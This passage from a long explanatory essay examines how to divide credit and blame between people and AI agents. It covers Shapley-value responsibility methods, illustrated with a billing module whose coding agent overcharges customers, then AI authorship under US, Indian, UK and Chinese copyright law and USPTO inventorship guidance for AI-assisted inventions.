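They then use the Shapley value to divide each kind of responsibility among individuals. In one example, three people need first aid after a car accident, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Each can help one victim. Any three bystanders could save everyone, so each has a forward responsibility of 1/4. If the first and third bystanders help and the others don't, the fourth gets all the strategic responsibility, because only the fourth knew for certain that their help would decide whether everyone survived.

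Causal responsibility also depends on how people would have reacted to one another. Suppose only the first bystander helps. If nothing would have persuaded the other three, they each get 1/3 of the responsibility. But if the fourth would have helped after seeing the third help, the third gets 2/3, and the second and fourth get 1/6 each.

In the billing case, suppose that only the engineer could see the contracts that gave the correct rounding rule, and the agent had to guess the rule without asking. The engineer has all the strategic responsibility, because only the engineer could have made sure that nobody was overcharged, by refusing to release the module. The engineer and the agent each have half the causal responsibility, because a luckier guess by the agent would also have prevented the overcharging.

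Baier and colleagues assume that every party can plan and act intentionally. They attribute chance events to an extra player called Nature, which never gets a share. If coding agents can't act intentionally, we should treat the agent's choices as Nature's. In the original story, the engineer's causal responsibility would rise from 1/2 to 1, because nobody else could have prevented the overcharging. In the variant with two settings, it would fall from 1/2 to 0, leaving nobody with any causal responsibility for the harm, because customers would have overpaid whatever the engineer did.

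In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) offer an answer to the baseline problem for harms. They calculate a group's coalition value by keeping its members' conduct as it was and assuming that everyone else does whatever would make the harm least likely.

In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the westbound car brakes, it has a 20% chance of failing to stop. The northbound car has a 60% chance. The coalition values are the probabilities of a crash:

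- If neither car brakes, a crash is certain, so the value for both cars together is 1.
- If only the westbound car fails to brake, the crash happens when the northbound car can't stop, so the value is 0.6.
- If only the northbound car fails to brake, the value is 0.2.
- If both brake, they crash only when neither can stop, so the value for the empty group is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12.

The westbound car adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 by joining first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 by joining second, so its share is the average, 0.64. The northbound car adds 0.08 or 0.4, so its share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 instead of 1, because the cars had a 0.12 chance of crashing even if both braked.

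### When the biggest contributor gets the most blame

Neither car braked, but the westbound car gets more than twice as much responsibility because its braking would have been more effective. Mu and Najib find this intuitive, but it has an awkward consequence for developers. If two developers release agents that both fail to check their rounding rules, the developer whose agent was better at checking would get more of the responsibility.

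A broader objection is that the shares depend on what the parties could have changed, not on whether they did anything wrong. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at an intersection. One ran a stop sign but could have done nothing else to avoid the accident. The other was driving within the speed limit and would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method that considers only consequences blames the law-abiding driver more.

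Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that they mean such methods to complement rules about conduct, not replace them. Following rules rigidly can also produce bad results. For example, avoiding a crash may matter more than obeying a speed limit. A firm could combine the two by first deciding who breached a duty, then dividing the blame only among them. If the engineer's review was careless but the developer took every reasonable precaution, the developer would get no blame, however much the overcharging depended on its agent.

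Friedenberg and Halpern's approach is another partial reply, because it reduces blame when preventing the harm would have had serious drawbacks. The law-abiding driver would get less blame because speeding is dangerous. But the approach would assign no blame to the driver who ran the stop sign, since nothing that driver could have done would have changed the outcome.

Yang and colleagues divide credit for a success by Shapley value, but use a different method for failures. After a failure, the team's score is 0, so the Shapley shares would have to add up to 0 and could penalise agents that tried to repair the mistake. Their method for failures instead looks for the first message that made the work go wrong, and rewards later messages that tried to correct it. They haven't tested this method. In the billing case, it would probably identify the agent's rounding rule as the first error, because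 the instruction could still have led to a good module. It would not identify the engineer's approval as the first error, though a better review would have prevented the overcharging.

Ye argues that even a complete record of contributions can't show whether a contribution was legitimate or whether it should reduce a person's professional credit. A Shapley share has the same limitation. If the agent gets 65 of the 100 points, the firm still has to decide whether to reduce the engineer's bonus, since it may want its engineers to use good tools.

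### Measuring coalition values in real work

In principle, a firm could measure coalition values instead of assuming them. It could ask engineers to build a billing module without the agent, run the agent without an engineer, and compare both results with what they achieve together. The number of combinations grows from 4 for two parties to 1,024 for ten. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of joining orders.

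Rerunning work is difficult even when every party is an AI model. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that removing one model changes what the later ones read, and they may respond quite differently. The effect of removing a model can also depend on the order in which the team works. Removing one model at a time from the full team takes less computation, but this test fails when two models supply the same essential information. The team can manage without one as long as it has the other, so both seem unimportant. The but-for test fails in the two-settings variant for the same reason.

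Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by asking a language model to trace each scored point in the final answer back to the agents that supplied or used the information behind it. They tested this on 50 medical questions with teams of three AI agents. Ordinary Shapley values took about 96 model calls per question, while tracing took about 14. Tracing's agreement with the ordinary values was 0.814, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.575 for removing one agent at a time. But the agents worked on separate parts of each question, whereas an engineer and a coding agent respond to each other's work.

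Tracing also works less well for blame. Jiang and colleagues found that, in more complex teams, corrupting the output of an agent that contributed little to the content could still ruin the result. Similarly, the engineer's approval adds nothing to the code, so tracing the module's content would give it little credit, but a careless approval can let any error through.

People are harder to test than AI agents because they remember. An engineer who has built a billing module with the agent can't build it again alone as if for the first time. The firm would have to randomly assign different engineers to work with or without the agent, which would give average shares for that kind of job instead of the shares for one module. The firm would also have to decide how long the engineers could spend, how to score the modules, and who would write the instruction when the agent worked "alone".

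Rare harms would be even harder to study. If the agent wrote a bad rounding rule once in a thousand modules, the firm could run the agent enough times to estimate that rate. The firm could also plant bad rules in the modules engineers review to learn how often they catch the error. But engineers who saw many planted errors would probably start checking more carefully than the billing engineer did.

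## What the US Copyright Office counts as human contribution

The US Copyright Office asks only which parts of a work a person created, so it doesn't have to estimate what each party would have achieved alone, as a firm using the Shapley value does. It examines about half a million applications for registration each year. Copyright begins when a person creates a work, whether or not they register it. But registration allows the owner to sue over copying, and courts then presume that the copyright is valid.

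The US Copyright Office summarised its test in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). Copyright protects the output of generative AI only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". These elements are the particular words, shapes, colours or sounds of a work, not the idea behind it. Anyone may draw a cat smoking a pipe, but an artist can own the copyright in a particular drawing of that cat, including its pose and markings.

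In 1965 the head of the U.S. Copyright Office asked whether a computer was merely "an assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and executed a work's expression. The Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), which explains how to register works containing AI-generated material, uses the same wording. The Office then asked for public comments, received more than 10,000, and set out its full reasoning in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025).

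### Works with no human author

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and claimed the copyright as the machine's owner. The Office refused to register it, and Thaler sued.

Judge Beryl Howell upheld the refusal in 2023, in an opinion that appears in CALI's *Chapter 14*, part of a copyright casebook. Howell reasoned that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and that machines don't need that encouragement. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 2025, noting that many provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children.

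On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The refusal leaves the appeals court's decision in force but doesn't mean the Supreme Court agrees with it.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* barely addresses joint work, because Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked autonomously. He later told the court that he had directed the machine, but Judge Howell refused to consider this because it contradicted his application. She acknowledged that it would be harder to decide how much human input makes the user of an AI system an author.

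### Four ways of contributing

Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the four situations that the Office distinguishes.

The simplest case is using AI as an assisting tool. An artist who uses AI to remove unwanted objects from a picture doesn't lose copyright in it. A novelist who asks a model for an outline, or a songwriter who asks for ideas, keeps full copyright in what they then write. *Copyright Office Says AI-Generated Works Based on Text Prompts Are Not Protected* (2025), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, quotes the Office's condition that the author is "referencing, but not incorporating, the output".

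In the second situation, a person writes prompts and the AI system produces the work. The Office says that prompts alone don't make the person an author, at least with current technology.

The third is giving the system something the person made, such as a drawing, that people can still perceive in the output. Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and used an AI system to turn it into a realistic image, *Rose Enigma*. Kashtanova's outline of the mask, placement of the features and arrangement of the stems were still visible in the image. The system added lighting, shadows, and depth to the nose, lips and rosebuds. According to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), the Office registered only the "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that was clearly perceptible and separable from the rest.

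Starting with your own picture does not guarantee registration. Skadden contrasts *Rose Enigma* with Ankit Sahni's application to register a picture he made by using AI to apply the style of a Van Gogh painting to a photograph he had taken. The Office refused to register the new picture, though Sahni could still own the copyright in the photograph.

Finally, a person can select, arrange or modify AI-generated material. If they do this creatively enough, copyright covers the selection, arrangement or changes, but not the generated material itself.

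### Why prompts alone are not enough

The Office argues that prompts convey ideas, while the AI system determines the expression. Its 2023 guidance compares prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. A user who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style can expect to get one, but the system determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

For the 2025 report, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture included the cat, glasses and pipe, but it lacked the requested "highly detailed wood environment" and had an incongruous human hand. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details that the prompt didn't specify, such as the cat's breed, size, pose and expression.

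One picture is weak evidence of how much control users have, but the Office later described twelve others in a 2026 court filing. The image generator Midjourney produced all twelve from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". They all show green ceramic pitchers that look like owls, but the shape, shade of green and eye colour vary widely. The prompt was the same every time, so it can't have determined those details.

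Revising a prompt many times doesn't change the Office's view. It calls this "re-rolling" the dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. The effort doesn't count either, because in 1991 the Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which hard work alone could earn copyright.

The Office says its conclusion could change, because AI systems might someday give users so much control that the system's contribution "would become rote or mechanical" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*). Courts already apply a similar standard to human helpers. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man had assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm in detail as it combined them. The court held that he could be the author of the result because the printer had only carried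 out his instructions.

In its 2026 filing, the Office says that the case doesn't concern image models released since early 2025, which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. If a user asks for a brass lamp on the left and the model changes only the lamp, the user has more control than someone who must accept or reject a whole new picture. But better models won't make short prompts sufficient, because even a model that followed every instruction perfectly would have to choose a breed if the user just asked for a cat.

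Sookman, a lawyer, objects that a prompt can contain expression as well as ideas. Courts sometimes protect a story's plot, sequence and other structure even when a copy repeats none of its sentences. If a novelist gives a model a twenty-page outline and the finished story follows it closely, the novelist's structure is perceptible in the story, much as Kashtanova's drawing is perceptible in *Rose Enigma*.

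The Office accepts that some prompts are creative enough to be copyrighted themselves, but says this doesn't make the output copyrightable. That is reasonable when the output only carries out the prompt's ideas. But when the output reproduces the prompt's expression, there seems to be little reason to protect a written outline less than a drawing. Under Sookman's argument, copyright would still cover only the structure the novelist supplied, not the sentences the model wrote.

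### Protected parts instead of percentages

The Office separates the parts of a work that a person created from the parts that AI generated, without calculating how much of the whole is human. Copyright covers only the human parts.

In the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, for example, Kashtanova wrote the text and generated the pictures in Midjourney, using what they described as "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office began to cancel the book's registration after discovering that Kashtanova hadn't disclosed the use of Midjourney. In February 2023 it decided to replace the registration with a narrower one, which covers the text and the selection and arrangement of the text and pictures. The pictures are not protected, so other people can copy one on its own without infringing Kashtanova's copyright.

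Arranging AI-generated pieces can be enough for copyright registration even when a person made none of them. In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, by Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI company Invoke. Keirsey started with a generated image, repeatedly selected regions of it, and had the software generate new material to fill them. The registration covers Keirsey's selection, coordination and arrangement of the material, not the individual pieces. However, the Office regards picking one finished picture from a set of four as accepting the system's work.

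Applicants must disclose AI-generated content and disclaim any that is more than "de minimis", or trivial. The form has one field for what the human author created and another for excluded material. Brief descriptions are enough, such as "text" in the first and "images generated by artificial intelligence" in the second. Applicants shouldn't name an AI system or its developer as a co-author simply because they used it. If they don't disclose AI-generated material, the Office may cancel the registration. A court may also disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the truth would have led the Office to refuse it.

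The Office has said that a disclaimer doesn't need to give "the precise proportions of the work" that each tool created, so the Office avoids the problem with Shapley shares, which depend on how many parties we count. If Kashtanova had generated another hundred pictures, their copyright in the text would have been the same. But the Office can't say whether Kashtanova deserves half the credit for the comic or nine-tenths. It also relies largely on what applicants report, which may differ from what logs would record.

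People who use AI can still register works under the rule. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and a year later it put the number of registrations for works created using AI in the thousands. Digital Camera World's *Can you copyright generative AI?* explains that a film with AI-generated special effects can be protected by copyright as a whole even if the effects themselves are not.

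### Allen v. Perlmutter

The main court case on prompts concerns Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition in 2022. Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts in Midjourney at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four images each time. Allen picked one, had Midjourney generate variations on it, and eventually accepted one of the results. He then edited it in Photoshop to fix flaws and improve cosmetic details, and increased its resolution with Midjourney's own tool and the program Gigapixel AI.

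Allen's September 2022 application named him as the sole author and didn't mention AI. The Office knew from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked for his prompts. Allen said they covered the scene, tone, colours, composition and style, but refused to disclose the wording. He said that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick.

The examiner accepted that the edits added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering them if Allen disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. Allen declined because he wanted copyright in the whole picture. The Office refused the application, rejected two requests to reconsider, and issued its final decision in September 2023. Allen sued in Colorado a year later.

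In August 2025 Allen asked the court to rule in his favour, comparing Midjourney to a camera. The Supreme Court held in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884) that copyright could protect photographs even though a machine produced them. Allen argued that an author need not physically make the work, and that people can own works that result partly from luck.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026) agrees that an author may use a machine, but says that Sarony earned copyright by posing the subject, choosing the costume and arranging the light. Allen hadn't claimed to have specified the number of people in his picture, their dresses or the position of the lights. Midjourney told users in its instructions that anything they left out would "be randomized", and warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce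 a cake.

In the Office's view, the number of prompts doesn't strengthen Allen's claim either. It found no sign that the first 623 influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. At each stage, Allen could only accept the whole image or try again.

Allen's other main argument is that artists can adopt accidents as their own. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings, the court suggested that if a clap of thunder made a copyist's hand slip, the copyist could keep the result and claim copyright in it. The Office answers that this remark was not part of the ruling and concerns an accident in the copyist's own work. It says a person can't adopt expression that somebody or something else produced. It cites a home builder who gave a contractor a rough sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, but did not become their author. Allen acknowledged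 that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

The Office's reply on adoption is convincing, because otherwise anyone who commissioned a painting could become its author by approving it. Its evidence on control is less complete, since it never saw Allen's prompts. The Office argues that no written description could have specified every important element of so complex a picture. That is probably right, but the prompts may still have determined some of those elements.

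The court does not appear to have ruled. Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, still listed the Office's reply as the latest news in June 2026. A ruling for the Office might not settle how much control a prompter needs, because courts normally overturn refusals to register only if they are unreasonable or contrary to law. The Office says that if Allen wins, the court can only tell it to reconsider the application, not order it to register the picture.

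### Snapshots, accidents and directors

Critics say that the Office demands more of people who use AI than of other artists. A tourist who takes a casual photograph usually gets copyright in it, while Allen gets none in an image that took hundreds of attempts. In an article on AI-generated images, Friedmann argues that the Office applies a much more permissive standard to human-authored works while insisting that it applies the same one to both.

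The Office answers that the tourist chose where to stand, where to point the camera and when to press the button, and that these choices fix what appears in the picture. Copyright in a photograph also has limits. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a court held that a photographer's copyright did not cover the pose of a father carrying his daughter, their clothes or the church behind them, because the photographer had captured these things but hadn't created them.

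This explains why effort doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't fully answer Friedmann. The tourist gets some protection for a few quick choices about framing. A prompter who specified the angle, distance and lighting would have made similar choices, if the system followed those instructions. The Office can reply that "soft light" describes countless possible pictures, whereas pointing a camera produces one. That reply gets weaker as instructions become more exact and systems follow them more closely.

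For the Copyright Office, the degree of human control matters, "rather than the predictability of the outcome". This is its answer to another objection, that chance plays a part in plenty of human art. Jackson Pollock didn't control exactly where each drop of paint landed, but the Office says that he chose the colours, the number of layers and the texture, and used his own body to apply the paint. A wildlife photographer can't tell an animal when to walk past, but chooses the angle, location, speed and exposure. The Office treats Midjourney's randomness as evidence about control, because one prompt can produce pictures that differ in subject and composition as well as in small details.

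Film directors are harder to distinguish from prompters, because they also create largely by instructing others. Complete Music Update (2025) reports that Universal Music compared a prompter to someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then claims to be a co-owner. The comparison fits a one-line prompt, but not a director who corrects take after take.

Allen makes a similar point about Sarony, citing an article that claims assistants staged the photograph and operated the camera. The Office says this is irrelevant because the Supreme Court did not consider it. That reply is sound as to what the case decided, but it doesn't explain why instructing an assistant should count for more than instructing a machine.

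Part of the explanation is that the people on a film set are human, so the camera operator and the composer can be authors of what they add. The production company can acquire their rights by contract or as their employer. Copyright can then cover the whole film, even though the director determined only some of its expression. An AI system has no rights to pass on. Howell rejected Thaler's claim to own the picture as the machine's employer because there was no copyright for him to receive.

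Some scholars think the distinction between ideas and expression will become harder to defend. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, predicts that creativity will increasingly lie in asking the right questions. The economist Joshua Gans, who was part of a group that advised the Office, complains in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt* that the Office's position neglects human insight. These are mainly arguments for rewarding a different kind of work. The Office rejects them as reasons to change the law because it thinks protecting AI-generated material would weaken people's incentive to create. The AI company Hugging Face told the Office that "very little to no innovation in generative AI" depends on the hope of copyright in outputs.

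### Who is the author of the billing module

US copyright can cover computer code, but the engineer would probably not be an author of the billing module. The closest precedent is *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989). A company's representative told programmers what tasks its software should perform and how it should sort data, but wrote none of the code. The court held that she was not an author. The billing engineer gave even less detail, and approving the code doesn't strengthen the engineer's claim to authorship, just as approving the drawings didn't strengthen the home builder's.

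The programmers in *S.O.S.*, however, could be authors, while the agent in the billing case can't be. The agent's developer didn't choose the module's lines of code, so the generated code would have no copyright.

Mentioning rounding in the instruction would not have changed this. A rounding rule is a method of calculation, which copyright doesn't cover, and the agent would still have chosen how to write the rule in code. But mentioning rounding could have prevented the overcharging.

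The engineer could have earned copyright by working differently. Applying the Office's four situations to the module gives these likely results:

| What the engineer does | What the engineer's copyright would cover |
|---|---|
| Gives a short instruction and approves the code | None of the generated code |
| Asks the agent for possible designs, then writes the code alone | The engineer's code |
| Gives the agent earlier code, which remains recognisable in the module | The earlier code that remains |
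| Rewrites some of the agent's functions | The rewritten parts, if creative enough |
| Chooses and organises functions that the agent generated separately | The selection and arrangement, if creative enough |

In most of these cases the employer would own the copyright, because the engineer wrote the code as part of the job. If the employer registered the module, it would have to disclaim any substantial part the agent generated.

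Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies that let AI write their software are documenting what their engineers contribute and keeping people involved in high-value projects. They also rely more on trade secrets, which can protect code with no human author as long as the code stays secret.

We can infer little from this result about how much credit the engineer deserves. An engineer with a Shapley share of 60 out of 100 would still own none of the code. An engineer who spent a week testing the module and changed nothing would also own none of it, however much credit the testing deserved.

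### Why having no author does not remove blame

If the module overcharges customers, the engineer can't escape blame by pointing out that the agent wrote the code. That fact matters for authorship, which depends on who chose the expression, but negligence depends on whether the engineer's carelessness caused the harm. The customers lost money because of how the module calculated their bills, and they would have lost the same amount if the engineer had typed every line.

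The Office treats authorship and liability as separate questions. *The Copyright Office and the First Two AI Reports* (Townsend Gard and Mgbojikwe, 2025) reproduces the Office's 2023 request for public comments. In one question, the Office asks how liability should be divided between the user who wrote the prompt and the developers of the system and dataset when AI output closely resembles a copyrighted work from the training data and the use is not fair use. In asking this, the Office assumes that a user might be liable for an output, whether or not the user is its author.

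A disclaimer on a registration form doesn't transfer blame to the AI system or its developer. It publicly identifies the parts of the code in which the firm can't claim copyright, but not who tested them or decided to release them. It could count against the firm in a dispute with customers by showing that the firm knew an AI system had written the code that calculated their bills.

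## How other copyright systems and patent offices assign credit

Stephen Thaler also tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* in India, but the Indian Copyright Office rejected the application in August 2026. US courts found that the picture had no human author, whereas India's registrar of copyrights, Unnat Pandit, found that it had one and that Thaler should have named himself as the author.

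### Whoever caused the work

Under Indian law, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created", as Thyagarajan explains in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*. Thaler applied for copyright in a picture, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the author, and argued that it had produced the picture without a prompt. Pandit replied that Thaler had designed the system, chosen how to train it and supplied the training material, including photographs he had taken himself. The application failed because Thaler refused to change the author's name. It might have succeeded if he had named himself, since Pandit accepted that AI-generated work can be original.

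Thaler both built the system and used it, so Pandit didn't have to choose between a developer and a user. In the billing example, the developer and the user are different parties. Pandit's reasons mostly favour the developer, who designed and trained the agent. But the developer had never heard of this module, which exists because the engineer asked for it.

The UK has had a similar rule since 1988. If a work has no human author, the law treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating it as its author. With generative AI, that will usually be whoever enters the prompt, according to the law firm RPC in *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. An older case, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), suggests that it could sometimes be the developer. In that dispute about a pool video game, the High Court held that the programmer had made the arrangements for the images on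 the screen and that the player had contributed nothing artistic. The billing engineer did more than a player does, but the engineer's employer could also claim to have made the arrangements, since it bought the agent and assigned the job.

The UK rule mainly determines who owns a work, rather than who deserves recognition for it. The same Act gives authors a right to be named, but not for computer-generated works. It's also unclear how many of these works qualify for copyright, because UK law requires originality. Courts usually look for originality in an author's creative choices, and a work with no human author may not contain any.

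The rule may not last. In March 2026 the government said it would prefer to remove protection from works with no human author and keep it for AI-assisted works to which a person contributed creatively (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*, published by the technology law society SCL, notes that the government found minimal evidence that anyone actively used the protection or that it affected creativity. But the government deferred the decision while it monitors developments, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026). If it removes the rule, the billing module will probably have no copyright in the UK either.

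### Prompts as evidence of creative choice

Chinese courts have sometimes credited users without a special rule for computer-generated works. In February 2023, Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic close-up of a young woman at dusk, which a blogger, Liu, reposted without permission. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that the image was Li's own work. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, or about $70, according to The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image*.

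Li chose more than 150 prompts, put them in order, set the generator's parameters, and kept adjusting until the image matched what he had in mind, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image for the first time* (2024). The court relied on this process, finding that it reflected his "aesthetic choices and personal judgment", in the words of China Justice Observer.

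Jason Allen told the US Copyright Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, but the Office gave him no credit for them. His count isn't really comparable to Li's. Li's prompts seem to have been descriptive terms that he combined, because the court gave him credit for their order, while Allen was counting attempts. The Office and the Beijing court disagree mainly about revision. The Office compares each new attempt to another roll of the dice, whereas the court saw Li's adjustments as steps towards an image he had already conceived. Which description is more accurate depends partly on the software. Stable Diffusion lets users keep the same random starting point, so a small change to the prompt can alter a picture instead of replacing it.

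Later claimants in China have had to prove that they made such choices. In another Beijing case, the claimant could not produce the original prompts and tried to recreate the image with the same software during the lawsuit. The court rejected this "after-the-fact simulation" because it only described the finished picture, the National Law Review reports. Users must show their original prompts, how they selected and modified the output, and what they were trying to create. The claimant lost the case and the appeal. In November 2026, an Italian judge similarly found that a ChatGPT session, offered as proof of authorship by the creators of the "Italian Brainrot" meme characters, didn't prove they had authored anything (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026, *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright*).

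In November 2025 a Shanghai court rejected an art company's claim to copyright in its Midjourney prompts as written works, as 정 (2026) explains in *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가*, a Korean legal column. The company had published images made with the prompts, and the defendants entered the same six prompts and got very similar pictures. The court found that the prompts only listed styles and subjects, that the combinations were conventional in art, and that they conveyed ideas instead of expression. A prompt with a narrative structure or unusual language might still qualify for copyright.

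The case also complicates the US Copyright Office's evidence that prompts give users little control. The Office's three-word prompt for an owl-shaped pitcher produced twelve quite different pitchers. The Shanghai company's prompts specified an art-nouveau style, a particular painter's manner, deep-sea creatures and mirror symmetry, and other people who used them got nearly the same images. A detailed prompt can evidently determine much of how a picture looks, even if a court regards the prompt as a list of ideas.

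Chinese courts continue to protect some AI-assisted work. In 2026 a Wuhan court ruled against a firm that had copied an entire 47-episode drama, changed its title and inserted advertisements, according to 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026). In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes, including copyright disputes, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026). The guidelines may make rulings more consistent. The billing engineer's claim would probably still fail in Beijing, because a short instruction and a brief review involve few choices that the engineer could prove.

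### Equal shares between people

Two co-authors usually own the copyright equally unless they agree otherwise. In the United States this holds even if one wrote nine-tenths of the work. Either co-author can use the work or grant non-exclusive licences, but must share any licensing profits with the other. UK courts are more willing to set unequal shares. In 2021 the High Court gave the singer Julia Kogan 20% of the copyright in the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*, and her co-author the rest.

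Equal division saves courts from measuring contributions, and co-authors who dislike it can contract for a different split. An AI agent can't negotiate a contract, own property or spend royalties, so the default gives it nothing, and the law doesn't reserve a share for it. If two engineers jointly rewrite some of the agent's functions creatively enough to earn copyright, each owns half of the rewritten parts. Under the Shapley value, by contrast, adding the agent as a third party could reduce both engineers' shares.

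Under US patent law, too, co-inventors' ownership doesn't depend on how much each contributed. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), a technician had contributed to only two of a patent's 55 claims, the numbered statements that define what it protects, but he co-owned the whole patent. He licensed it to U.S. Surgical while Ethicon, the other owner's licensee, was suing the company.

### Who conceived the invention

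A US patent credits the people who conceived the invention. Conception means forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention." The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research. Setting a general goal or building what someone else conceived isn't enough to earn credit.

Patents can therefore reward a part of the work that copyright does not cover. Suppose the engineer had devised a new rounding method, described it fully, and asked the agent to code it. The engineer would have conceived the method without being the author of any code. The method might still not qualify for a patent, because US courts often treat methods of calculation as abstract ideas. In the original story, the engineer never thought about rounding and so did not conceive any part of the method.

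In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human can be an inventor. It left open how to treat inventions that people make with an AI system's help. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has since given examiners two different answers.

Under the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), issued that February, a person had to contribute significantly to every claim that had no other human inventor. The Office took its test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about human co-inventors, and it has three requirements:

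- The person contributed significantly to conceiving the invention or, in some unpredictable fields, to making it work.
- The contribution was not insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention.
- The person did more than explain what was already known.

The Office applied this test even to someone working alone with an AI system, in effect asking whether the user would have qualified as a co-inventor if the system had been a person. It acknowledged that an AI system might do things that would count as inventing if a human did them. Patently-O's *Joint Inventorship* (2024) raises the objection that human co-inventors conceive the whole invention between them, but when one person makes a significant contribution alongside an AI system, there may be part of the invention that no human conceived. Opponents could argue that the law requires complete human conception.

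The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* replaced that approach in November 2025. The Office now compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. It uses the *Pannu* test only to decide which of several people are joint inventors. If one person worked with an AI system, examiners ask whether that person conceived the invention.

### A transaxle under both tests

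*Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (Kim, Kumar and Sked, 2024) presents one of the 2024 examples, in which two engineers at a toy company, Ruth and Morgan, use an AI system to design a transaxle (a car's combined transmission and axle). The version below gives all the work to Ruth, because the *Pannu* test would still apply between two people. The 2025 notice contains no examples, so the last column applies its wording to the same facts.

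| What Ruth does | February 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an original transaxle design and accepts the result | Not an inventor, because she only stated the problem | Probably not an inventor, because she had a goal and no solution |
| Builds that design exactly, in steel | Not an inventor, because building is not conceiving and steel is a standard choice | Probably not an inventor, for the same reasons |
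| Experiments with another AI design, whose casing splits horizontally, and creates a new layout with her own clip fastener | Inventor, because the layout and clip are significant contributions | Inventor if she conceived the whole design, including the horizontal split |

The tests differ most in the last row. Under the 2024 test, Ruth only had to add enough of her own. Under the 2025 test, she must have conceived everything in the claim, but the AI system suggested the horizontal split. She can point out that inventors have always been free to take ideas from books and advisers, and that the Office now says they can take them from AI systems too. But if adopting an idea always counted as conceiving it, she would also have conceived the first design as soon as she read it. Courts have held that a person who recognises the value of somebody else's invention hasn't conceived it. It's unclear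 whether they will say the same when no other person was involved.

The 2025 wording therefore looks stricter, but Rich and Borella (2025) expect the Office to be more lenient in practice. They attribute the new guidance to a change of administration, since both versions rest on the same court decisions. They also say the Office is encouraging examiners to grant more patents. Examiners generally presume that the people named on an application are the inventors, so they are unlikely to ask Ruth who thought of the horizontal split.

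The 2024 examples also cover developers. IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024) recounts that Maverick, who oversaw the creation of the AI system Ruth used, is not an inventor because he didn't know of any problem involving transaxles. In the USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, the data scientist who trained a general model for predicting how drugs bind to proteins isn't an inventor of the resulting drug either. But IPKat notes that a professor and an AI expert who build a model specifically to optimise drugs for one kind of therapy count as inventors of the compound it produces. On this reasoning, the billing agent's developer would have no claim to a rounding method, because it built the agent for coding in general.

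### Patents that nobody invented

The Office's guidance doesn't bind courts, and judges have not yet ruled on the 2025 approach, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A competitor accused of copying the transaxle would have good reason to argue that Ruth didn't invent it.

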